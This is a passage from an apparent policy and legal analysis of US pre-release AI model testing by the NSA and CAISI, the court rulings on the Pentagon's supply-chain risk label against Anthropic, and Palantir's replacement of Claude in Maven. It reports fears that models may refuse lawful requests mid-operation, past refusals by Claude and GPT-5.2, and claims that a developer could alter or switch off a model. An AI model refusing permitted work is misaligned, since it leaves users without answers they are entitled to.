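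A calculation with invented figures shows why a company might join even if nobody threatened it. Suppose a new model would earn $300 million a month, so waiting the full 30 days would cost at most about $300 million. Suppose the developer's existing models earn $3 billion a month, and an angry government could find a way to suspend them for a month. Refusing would then cost more on average than joining if it raised the chance of a suspension by more than 10 percentage points. If joining caused no delay, any increase in that chance would make refusing the more expensive choice.

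Anthropic's exclusion by the Pentagon and the suspension of its models in June make it plausible, though they do not prove, that officials would punish a company for staying out of the pre-release programme. The two events show other developers how much the government can do to a company it distrusts. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

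A developer that suspected retaliation would have trouble proving it, because the test is classified and the developer could not easily compare its result with a competitor's. The order also creates no right to sue over how officials apply it. The developer could still challenge a later punishment under other laws, but that takes time, and customers may leave in the meantime.

Companies may also want to take part. A developer may prefer to learn from the NSA before release that its model can attack power stations, rather than from the news afterwards. A record of cooperation could also help if criminals later misuse the model. Anthropic promised earlier access to important models when it was trying to restore good relations with the government. Because companies have these reasons to take part, nearly universal participation would be weak evidence of coercion. If a large contractor declined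 and kept its contracts and permissions, that would be much better evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but no such refusal is publicly known. For now, participation is legally voluntary, but it is doubtful that a large federal supplier is free to decline in practice.

### Testing a model and using it

A government may want access to an unreleased model to test how dangerous it is or to use it in its operations. Testing needs a limited number of staff for a limited time and produces a report, while operational use needs capacity, support and a contract, and can go on for years.

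The order does not clearly separate these purposes. It provides for government "access" subject to appropriate rules on "use", without limiting that access to testing. NSPM-11, a memorandum Trump signed three days later, is about operations and directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff. The NSA has a central role in the first programme and is an obvious customer under the second.

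The NSA was already using Mythos before either document existed. In May, Curry (2026) wrote in *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* that the agency was reportedly using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's software and comparing it with its other tools. By August it was using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. Testing the model this way is hard to separate from using it, because an analyst who measures how well Mythos finds weaknesses in a Russian network also gets a list of those weaknesses.

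The case for giving the NSA the job is strong. Its staff break into well-defended networks for a living, so they are better placed than most civilian officials to judge whether a model would help a skilled attacker. A realistic test may also involve secret techniques. In May, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, argued for giving the agency "the most capable hacking tools" and said "it would be insane not to do that, right?" (Defense One, 2026).

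But the NSA has interests that a neutral tester would not. In the Heron example, an NSA tester might use the model on 10 March to find a serious flaw in a popular email server. The agency could tell the manufacturer, which would protect American users, or it could keep quiet and use the flaw to read a foreign ministry's email. The secret might not last long, since the trusted partners receive Heron on 1 April and could find the same flaw. But three weeks could be enough for the agency to break in and install another way in.

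The government has a process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws, and a charter published in 2017 makes the NSA its secretariat. The order's clearinghouse should also help get flaws repaired, but the order does not require the NSA to report every flaw it finds while testing a developer's model.

The problem extends to the NSA's director, who also commands US Cyber Command, which conducts military cyber operations, according to a nominee's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026). The director decides which models are covered, and a low threshold would give the agency early access to more models. The scheme is voluntary, which provides some check, because developers might stop cooperating if the NSA labelled ordinary models dangerous.

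Government analysts may also be tempted to use test copies for operations. Developers often remove safeguards from the versions they give to government testers, who need to see what a model can do without them. Using such a copy for operations would give the government nearly unrestricted use that it hadn't negotiated. Access logs would help detect this if someone outside the operational team read them.

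One agency could do both jobs if it kept them apart. It would need separate staff and separate copies of the model, a rule that testers delete their copies when the review ends, and an independent check on what happens to the flaws they find. The order mentions none of these measures specifically. The framework may include some of them, but developers' customers cannot check while it is secret.

### The Commerce Department, Britain and China

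The Commerce Department already had a programme closer to pure testing. Its testing centre, CAISI, began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

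CAISI tests for biological and chemical weapons risks as well as hacking. Under the new agreements it can test models in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Its task force also lets experts from other agencies join the tests. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't justify handing cyber testing to the NSA, because Commerce could have brought in the NSA's experts. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order settled most of this dispute in the NSA's favour, though BGR noted that the signed version added the commerce secretary to the list of officials to consult.

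CAISI's main weakness is its size. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that it lacked the staff and computing power of technology companies (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026). Its budget is $10 million a year. It has also been unstable. The administration removed one director within days of his appointment in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press). Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Senator Ted Budd had asked about reports that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing test results (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*,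 2026).

Civilian control also leaves some conflicts of interest. CAISI is part of the department that suspended Anthropic's models in June, so a developer that shows CAISI a dangerous capability is in effect showing an export regulator.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. It is a research body within the government's technology department and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* described its agreement with Microsoft as similar to the American one. The institute does not conduct intelligence operations or license exports, so developers have less reason to fear what it will do with a bad result, but it also has little power if they stop cooperating. Most frontier developers are American, and the US government could order them to end the institute's access even if they wanted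 to continue it.

Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with their government in ways that are voluntary for American companies. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with the state's intelligence work. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Under rules from 2023, companies offering the public generative AI that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. An American developer can refuse its government and sue it, as Anthropic did, but a Chinese developer that did so would have little chance of success.

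The American programme gives the NSA no early access to Chinese models, some of which are close to the frontier. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3, released in July, performed close to the best American models in independent tests. The NSA can download such a model on the day it comes out, like everyone else.

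## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion, since March 2026

Anthropic filed two cases against the Pentagon on 9 March 2026, one in San Francisco and one in Washington, D.C. Hegseth had excluded the company under two laws, Section 3252 and FASCSA. A company can challenge a Section 3252 designation in an ordinary federal trial court, but it must take a FASCSA challenge directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Both courts considered the same events, but Anthropic won in San Francisco in August and lost in Washington in September.

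### What the two laws require

Congress wrote both laws to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Section 3252 responded to concerns in 2010 that global supply chains had exposed the Pentagon to counterfeit parts and malicious code. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. In its 2012 instructions for applying the law, the Pentagon described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

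FASCSA's definition is similar. It covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" the technology, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But Mondaq notes that this can be "any person", not only an adversary. The last verb is also "manipulate" instead of "subvert", which more strongly implies bad faith. Much of the disagreement between the judges is about these differences in wording.

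| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
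| Who gets notice | Congressional committees, but not the supplier in advance | The supplier, with a chance to respond first, unless the case is urgent |
| What officials can exclude | The supplier's products from national security systems | The supplier's technology from the agency's contracts and subcontracts |
| Which court reviews it | A federal trial court, then the regional appeals court | The D.C. Circuit |

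FASCSA reaches further than Section 3252 in most respects. A contractor that used Claude to process routine Pentagon paperwork would probably fall outside Section 3252, because its work involves no national security system, but FASCSA could still apply. FASCSA protects the supplier more only in its notice requirements, and Anthropic did not get that protection in time. According to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the D.C. Circuit, the company learned of the exclusion on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed it, and did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

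### The California ruling on Section 3252

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation as it stood on 27 February, before Trump's and Hegseth's posts. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and move to other developers, as long as it followed the ordinary rules. The government appealed in April but did not ask for an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

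They also agreed that Lin could decide the case on the written record, as Parloff reported in a live account of the July hearing. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Her opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Section 3252 is about covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product, but Anthropic had openly refused a contract term and explained why.

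Michael had written in his March memo that restrictive terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto", and that this met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. In court the government relied more on the prediction that a company that had criticised the Pentagon in the press and questioned a use of its product might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found nothing in the record to support that prediction. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed only in that officials did not trust it. Many technology suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. If distrust were enough, she reasoned, the secretary could use the label on any supplier he found arrogant or difficult, and the limits Congress wrote into the law would mean nothing.

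Hegseth had also skipped steps that the law requires. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discussed none. One obvious measure was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The Pentagon's rules also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. He said that a reorganisation had given his office the job, but Lin pointed out that nobody had changed the rule.

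She concluded that the official reasons were probably a pretext. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in future updates. The dropped claim had been the main argument in the memo, which was the only analysis behind the designation, although officials can abandon a bad argument and still be sincerely worried.

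### The finding of retaliation

Lin also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can then avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

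Much of the evidence came from the posts of 27 February, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and attacked its ideology. Michael's memo also listed the company's behaviour in the press as one reason for the designation. Before the dispute became public, no official had recorded any supply-chain concern about Anthropic, and the Pentagon had granted it a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

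The government replied that it would have excluded Anthropic for rejecting the contract term even if the company had said nothing publicly. Lin answered that signing the contract would not have removed the risk if, as the government's lawyers claimed, Anthropic could secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed.

The government also argued that it was acting as a customer, and courts let public bodies take more account of speech when choosing contractors than when regulating citizens. Lin answered that a customer can stop buying but cannot forbid thousands of other companies from dealing with the seller. She added that the government would lose even under the more lenient test for contractors. At the hearing, she asked whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

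Anthropic's Fifth Amendment due process claim also succeeded. Lin relied partly on a ruling the D.C. Circuit had made nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. That court had said the government must show a company its unclassified evidence and let it reply before labelling it a security risk, unless there is a particular need for urgency. A reply might have mattered a good deal in Anthropic's case, because the company could have corrected Michael's belief that it could switch Claude off during an operation.

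Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, disagreed with the ruling in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that commanders face when a supplier on which missions depend reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Lin's answer would be that the Pentagon can avoid that uncertainty by buying from someone else, which her ruling allowed.

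### What the permanent injunction covers

Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings between military contractors and Anthropic, and the steps agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order. The government had already conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban, although he had never withdrawn it. Lin also issued an injunction, reasoning that agencies could resume carrying out Trump's order if the court only cancelled the designation. The injunction binds the agencies but not Trump, whom Anthropic had not sued, and it excludes a few bodies that had taken no part, such as the Federal Reserve's board. Lin refused to delay it for seven days because the government had been under the preliminary injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

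The injunction protects Anthropic's right to compete for federal work, but agencies may still lawfully end their contracts with the company or choose another developer.

Anthropic cited *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case, to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using one company's products. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown this. She instead blocked the agencies from carrying out the order because the government was retaliating for speech and had given no fair hearing. A later president with a better reason and a fair procedure might be able to issue a similar order.

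### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on FASCSA

The appeals court in Washington was less receptive from the start. On 8 April, a three-judge panel refused Anthropic's request to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while the case went on. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In an early sign of how the speech claim would fare, the panel also said that a refusal by Anthropic had prompted the exclusion, as an excerpt in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) shows.

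The judges agreed to hear the case quickly and held the hearing on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box".

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one, in an opinion by Katsas (No. 26-1049). According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law's meaning in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government therefore did not have to show that Anthropic was likely to cause harm.

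#### The evidence of risk

The majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during fighting, and the majority found that fear reasonable.

Both incidents look like weaker grounds for the exclusion in Lin's account. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, while the military used Claude Gov. Anthropic had worked with the health agency to fix the problem. The objection to an operation may have been only the executive's question to a software vendor, and Amodei had already cleared up the matter with the Pentagon. The majority did not have to settle these points under its test, because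 a secretary can reasonably worry about an incident that turned out to be harmless.

The majority's point about training is more persuasive. By then the government had dropped the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. Suppose an officer asks Claude to rank an enemy's ammunition depots by importance, and Claude refuses because its training has made it cautious about violence. The officer gets no answer, even though nobody at Anthropic has altered the system since delivery and perhaps nobody there would object to the request. Testing before deployment reduces this risk, but testers cannot try every question that might come up in a war.

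Updates are a weaker ground for the decision, because an official who distrusts the next version of Claude can keep the old one.

#### Why a bad motive was unnecessary

Anthropic argued that FASCSA covers only malicious conduct. The majority disagreed, reading "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests is arranging how the model works, and a refusal leaves an officer without a needed answer even if the developer meant well.

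The majority held that FASCSA does not require a bad motive and, according to Steptoe, did not dispute Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had acted without one.

#### The missing notice

FASCSA normally entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes it, and Anthropic had received neither. The majority called this a harmless error, because hearing from Anthropic first "would not have affected the [Secretary's] decision". Anthropic had responded afterwards, and its answers had not changed Hegseth's mind. The majority rejected the constitutional due process claim on similar grounds. It found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair opportunity to object, and noted that the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.

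The war distinguishes this case from the Hesai case, in which the government had shown no urgency, but the reasoning about harm is harder to accept. Hegseth had told the country that his decision was final, and someone who has done that is less likely to change his mind than someone still deciding. His silence afterward is therefore poor evidence of what he would have done if Anthropic had been able to respond before he decided. Lin had quoted the D.C. Circuit's statement in the Hesai case that it "cannot presume" a chance to respond would have made no difference. Under the September ruling, officials also benefit from being stubborn, since the more firmly an official has made up his mind, the easier it is to call the missing notice harmless.

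#### The speech claim

The majority agreed that Anthropic's public statements were protected and that the exclusion hurt the company, but it found "no causal connection" between the statements and the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term it considered essential, and the Pentagon is allowed to exclude a supplier for that reason.

The sequence of events gives this view some support. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and said that Anthropic could avoid it by accepting "all lawful uses". He probably would not have offered that option if he had only wanted to punish a critic. But Amodei had been publicly criticising the military use of AI since January, and Michael had listed hostility in the press among his reasons for the exclusion. The majority also gave weight to Anthropic's concerns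 about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. It is awkward to treat a company's disagreement as evidence that it is dangerous and then find that its opinions had nothing to do with the decision. The majority might reply that the views a supplier expresses to a customer help to predict what it will do, and that officials may use them in this way without punishing anyone.

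### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, as Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. In her dissent, she concluded that FASCSA requires the same kind of malicious intent as Section 3252 and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully.

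Her conclusion would have decided the case, because the majority accepted that Anthropic had shown no bad motive. If the law requires one, the exclusion fails no matter how much a court defers to Hegseth's judgement about risk. The court would not have needed to decide whether the missing notice was harmless or whether Hegseth was punishing speech.

The law's wording solidly supports her reading. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions, and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering more of the same kind of thing. For example, people understand that a museum sign forbidding visitors to "scratch, stain or otherwise alter" the paintings doesn't apply to the restorer. "Extract data" also fits the pattern if it means stealing data, since almost every program extracts data in a harmless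 sense.

The majority's reading, by contrast, makes the earlier words nearly redundant, because anyone who sabotages a product or hides a malicious function in it has also arranged or controlled how it works. If "manipulate" covers any such arrangement or control regardless of motive, Congress had no reason to mention malice.

The majority's reading also has textual support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it didn't mean to require malice for the others. It also wrote "any person" where the older law has "adversary", and a court should assume that the change had a purpose. But the change supports the majority less than it seems to, because it only broadens who can pose a risk, so that a disgruntled American engineer counts as well as a foreign spy. It doesn't define what the person has to do. Henderson's reading gives the change a sensible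 purpose without treating every product limit as manipulation, and on the text alone it seems the better one.

### How both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different decisions, and neither has authority over the other. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, so D.C. Circuit rulings do not bind it, and Lin could not cancel a FASCSA exclusion. Anthropic is therefore free of the Section 3252 designation, but the FASCSA exclusion alone still keeps the company's products out of Pentagon contracts.

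The rulings are consistent on what the statutes mean. A company that openly and honestly refuses a contract term is not an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, but it can still be a "person" who might "manipulate" one in the majority's broad sense. The D.C. Circuit distinguished Lin's decision on this basis rather than rejecting it.

The constitutional findings are much harder to reconcile. Lin held that speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection. Lin was reviewing much broader measures, which may explain part of the difference. Refusing to buy from a company that rejects your terms is a normal commercial decision, but telling every military contractor to stop dealing with it and every civilian agency to drop it looks more like punishment. A judge could believe that the Pentagon had a contractual reason for refusing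 to buy and a retaliatory one for the broader measures.

But that doesn't explain everything, because Lin also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation, which was about as narrow as the FASCSA exclusion. Hegseth signed both on the same day, and according to Mondaq the two cases rest on the same record. The judges drew opposite conclusions about why he acted, and the rule on proof widened the difference. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial reason, the government had to prove that it would have acted anyway, and it failed. The D.C. Circuit found no link between the speech and the exclusion, so the government did not have to prove this.

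### Is an ordinary supplier a supply-chain risk?

To test the majority's reading on a less controversial product, suppose a company sells the Army mapping software that runs on the Army's own computers. The licence forbids using the maps to choose targets, and the company refuses the Army's request to remove that term.

If the restriction exists only in the licence, the software will still do whatever an officer asks, and the company has not obviously manipulated anything. But if the company has also built the software so that it will not send coordinates to a weapon, it fits the definition on the majority's reading, because it "arranges" how the product works in a way that denies the Army a function it wants. It makes no difference whether the company dislikes war, fears lawsuits or wants to charge extra for that function.

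To exclude a company that fits the definition, the secretary must also find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. This requirement ought to protect the map company, because the Army could buy different maps. But it did not protect Anthropic, which had offered to help the Pentagon switch to a competitor. If a court accepts the secretary's word that an ordinary change of supplier would not be enough, companies must rely mostly on his restraint for protection.

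Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks about a cloud provider that says it will cut off service if the government does not pay. Such a provider controls the service and threatens to deny it, so it fits the definition at least as well as Anthropic does. The firm also mentions a logistics contractor that will not send staff into a war zone without protection. That contractor is probably safe, because FASCSA deals with information technology. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk.

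The government responds that Anthropic is not an ordinary supplier. It argues that nobody can tell how a model will behave in every situation by reading its numerical settings, whereas anyone can see what a mapping program refuses to do. It also argues that a company that has announced strong moral views about war has a motive to alter its product secretly, unlike a map company arguing about price. The government says an ordinary decision to stop buying would not be enough, because Claude could come back into military systems through a subcontractor.

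These worries are sensible, but the law can address secret changes without the majority's broad reading. Secretly altering a model to frustrate its user is malicious on almost any view, so evidence of that risk would also satisfy Henderson's test. The broad reading matters only when a supplier limits its product openly, and in that case the comparison with the map company holds.

The argument that models are unpredictable also applies to every AI developer. OpenAI's public GPT-5.2 refused far more of the veterans' military questions than Claude did, and OpenAI's classifiers can block a Pentagon user's request. By the majority's definition, OpenAI "controls" its product more directly than Anthropic controlled Claude. The Pentagon has not excluded OpenAI, because it accepts the company's terms and trusts it, but a later secretary might not.

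Michael has since given a simpler explanation than the government's lawyers did. On 20 November he told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk because, "frankly, they don't want to do the things that we need them to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon's suppliers could not work under them. Those restrictions go well beyond the two limits that Anthropic defended in the negotiations. He may have meant the company's general usage policy, which bans weapons design and would apply to a defence contractor that bought Claude as an ordinary customer.

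If Claude's licence forbids the work of a missile maker whose engineers depend on the model, the company would know this from reading the licence and could buy another model. Michael did not mention secret changes to Claude. By his account, a supplier becomes a risk when it refuses terms that the Pentagon needs, and the map company has refused such terms.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It says the majority took a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" and applied it to potentially every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case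 over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Anthropic also challenges the rulings on notice, due process and speech, and points to the conflict with Lin's decision.

A week later, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic. They included Catholic theologians and former national security officials, among them former CIA director Leon Panetta, according to Foretek (2026) in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

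In its opposition, filed on 18 November, the government told the court that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Full appeals courts usually save rehearings for important questions or conflicts between rulings. The government's argument is easier to defend if the ruling depends on the unusual features of Anthropic and Claude. But if refusing a contract term can make any technology supplier a risk, as Michael's remarks two days later implied, the question is important to the whole industry.

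Most petitions of this kind fail. But Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought that the full court would probably take this one, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, however, and on 2 December Lotshaw (2026) reported in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* that the full court had declined to reconsider a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. Four judges in that case said that later government disclosures had made the facts behind the ruling out of date, so the refusal may be weak evidence about Anthropic's chances.

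The court had not publicly ruled on the petition by 3 December. If it denies the petition, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case. If it grants the petition, the Pentagon can probably keep excluding Claude while the full court considers the matter, since the judges declined in April to suspend the exclusion.

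## Defence contractors, chips and electricity

While Anthropic waits for the D.C. Circuit, the FASCSA exclusion also affects companies outside the lawsuit. Contractors and their subcontractors may have to remove Claude from their work for the Pentagon. The best-documented case is Palantir, whose Maven software relied on Claude.

### What Claude did in Maven

Palantir's Maven Smart System came out of Project Maven, which Google left. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. A user can select a target on the map, compare the weapons that could reach it, and order the strike without leaving the program.

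Separate computer-vision models find vehicles and other objects in the footage. Claude worked with their results and with text. An analyst could ask it questions in ordinary language, give it documents to analyse, or have it look for patterns in thousands of detections. Officials often used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors, according to a source in the BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished.

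An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that would cut 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the software. His figure also covers all the AI in Maven, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributed.

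### What replacing it took

In March 2026, Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because it had used Anthropic's technology to build many of the system's prompts and workflows. A prompt is the instruction a program sends to a model. Suppose Claude's prompt is to read a patrol report and return the location, then the time, and the next step in the program puts the location on a map. A different model might return the time first or add a sentence of explanation, and the next step could then fail or mark the wrong place. For each workflow, engineers have to rewrite the prompt, run old reports through the new model and check the results.

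Palantir's commercial customers can choose from a catalogue of models, but on classified networks Maven had only Claude. In remarks quoted by CSIS, Michael said that each new model needed a lot of work to fit it into the protected systems before Palantir could start moving its workflows.

On 11 October, about seven and a half months after Hegseth's order, Sankar said of Anthropic's AI, "It's already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael's account in September suggests that Maven may have switched much earlier. The replacements are models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

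Sankar also said that the change had no operational impact. That is plausible, because the phase-out let staff keep using Claude while engineers prepared the other models. An overnight cut-off would have been much harder to manage.

The cost of replacing Claude is not publicly known, and it can't be worked out from the $1.3 billion ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract. The cost did not noticeably slow Palantir's growth. Palantir (2026) reported US government revenue of $953 million for the third quarter, 96 percent more than a year earlier.

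The Pentagon now depends less on any one model but more on Palantir. On 9 March, days after Hegseth designated Anthropic, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Palantir's Maven would become a program of record, which gives it stable, long-term funding (Reuters, in The News International, *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*). If replacing one model inside Maven took months, replacing Maven would presumably take longer.

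### What other contractors must do

The duties come from two standard contract clauses. One covers what a company declares when it bids, and the other covers what it does once it has the contract. According to Mondaq, a contractor has no duty to remove Claude or certify anything until a Pentagon contracting officer directs it in writing, for example by adding the order to its contract. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, set out what the clause on performance then requires:

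- The contractor checks SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new exclusion orders at least every three months.
- If an order could affect its supply chain, it makes a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied or used the excluded product under the contract.
- If it finds the product, it tells the contracting officer within three business days.

The contractor must also report, within 10 business days, its plan for correcting the problem (Mayer Brown, 2026). Subcontractors at every tier have the same duties. A contractor can ask for a waiver for a particular programme.

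The ban covers only work done under the contract. Suppose an aerospace firm makes missiles for the Pentagon and seats for airlines. Its missile engineers may not use Claude to write test software for the missile, and a subcontractor may not use it to translate the missile's manual. The firm's seat designers and the staff who write its job advertisements can keep using Claude. But the firm must be able to show that it keeps these uses separate, which is difficult if all its engineers share one Claude subscription.

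In practice, the demands have been less orderly than the clauses. In July, Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) described agencies and prime contractors (the companies that contract directly with the government) asking firms to identify and remove Anthropic products and certify that they no longer used them. Even offices within the same agency sent materially different certifications. A small supplier to three prime contractors might therefore have to sign three different statements about the same software.

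The deadline, which Hegseth originally set for 27 August, also moved. A Pentagon memo of 6 March allowed 180 days, until 2 September, and a second memo, stamped 2 April and obtained by Breaking Defense (2026), set another 180-day limit. By late September, the deadline was 30 September.

The exclusion can lose Anthropic customers whom it does not legally cover, because cautious firms have good reason to do more than the law requires. A knowingly false certification can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government, whereas a company that drops Claude faces only the trouble of switching. In March, lawyers who thought the ban might fail in court still told Reuters that they expected contractors such as Lockheed Martin to obey it. After the September ruling, the National Law Review advised defence contractors to treat the order as an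 active compliance requirement.

### What contractors want

Palantir mainly wants to be able to change models. *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Sankar on the dispute: "Yes, we were stuck in the middle. I don't regret it." He said that Palantir still works with Anthropic and has put a lot of effort into letting customers swap models safely. Being able to swap models also protects Palantir if it loses a supplier in a crisis. A developer's guarantee of service would help little if the government banned that developer, but Palantir could still switch to a tested replacement.

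Palantir has a commercial interest in customers switching between models, because it sells the software that lets them do so. Sankar says the ability to choose models has driven the company's commercial growth. The military has less choice, because Pentagon users can pick among the models in Maven but cannot pick Claude.

*Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, September 2025) reported that Anthropic had turned down contractors working for federal law enforcement who wanted exceptions to its limits on use for tasks including surveillance of Americans. The account comes from two unnamed officials, who did not identify the contractors. The officials said Claude was in some cases the only leading model cleared for top-secret work, so these firms could not simply buy another.

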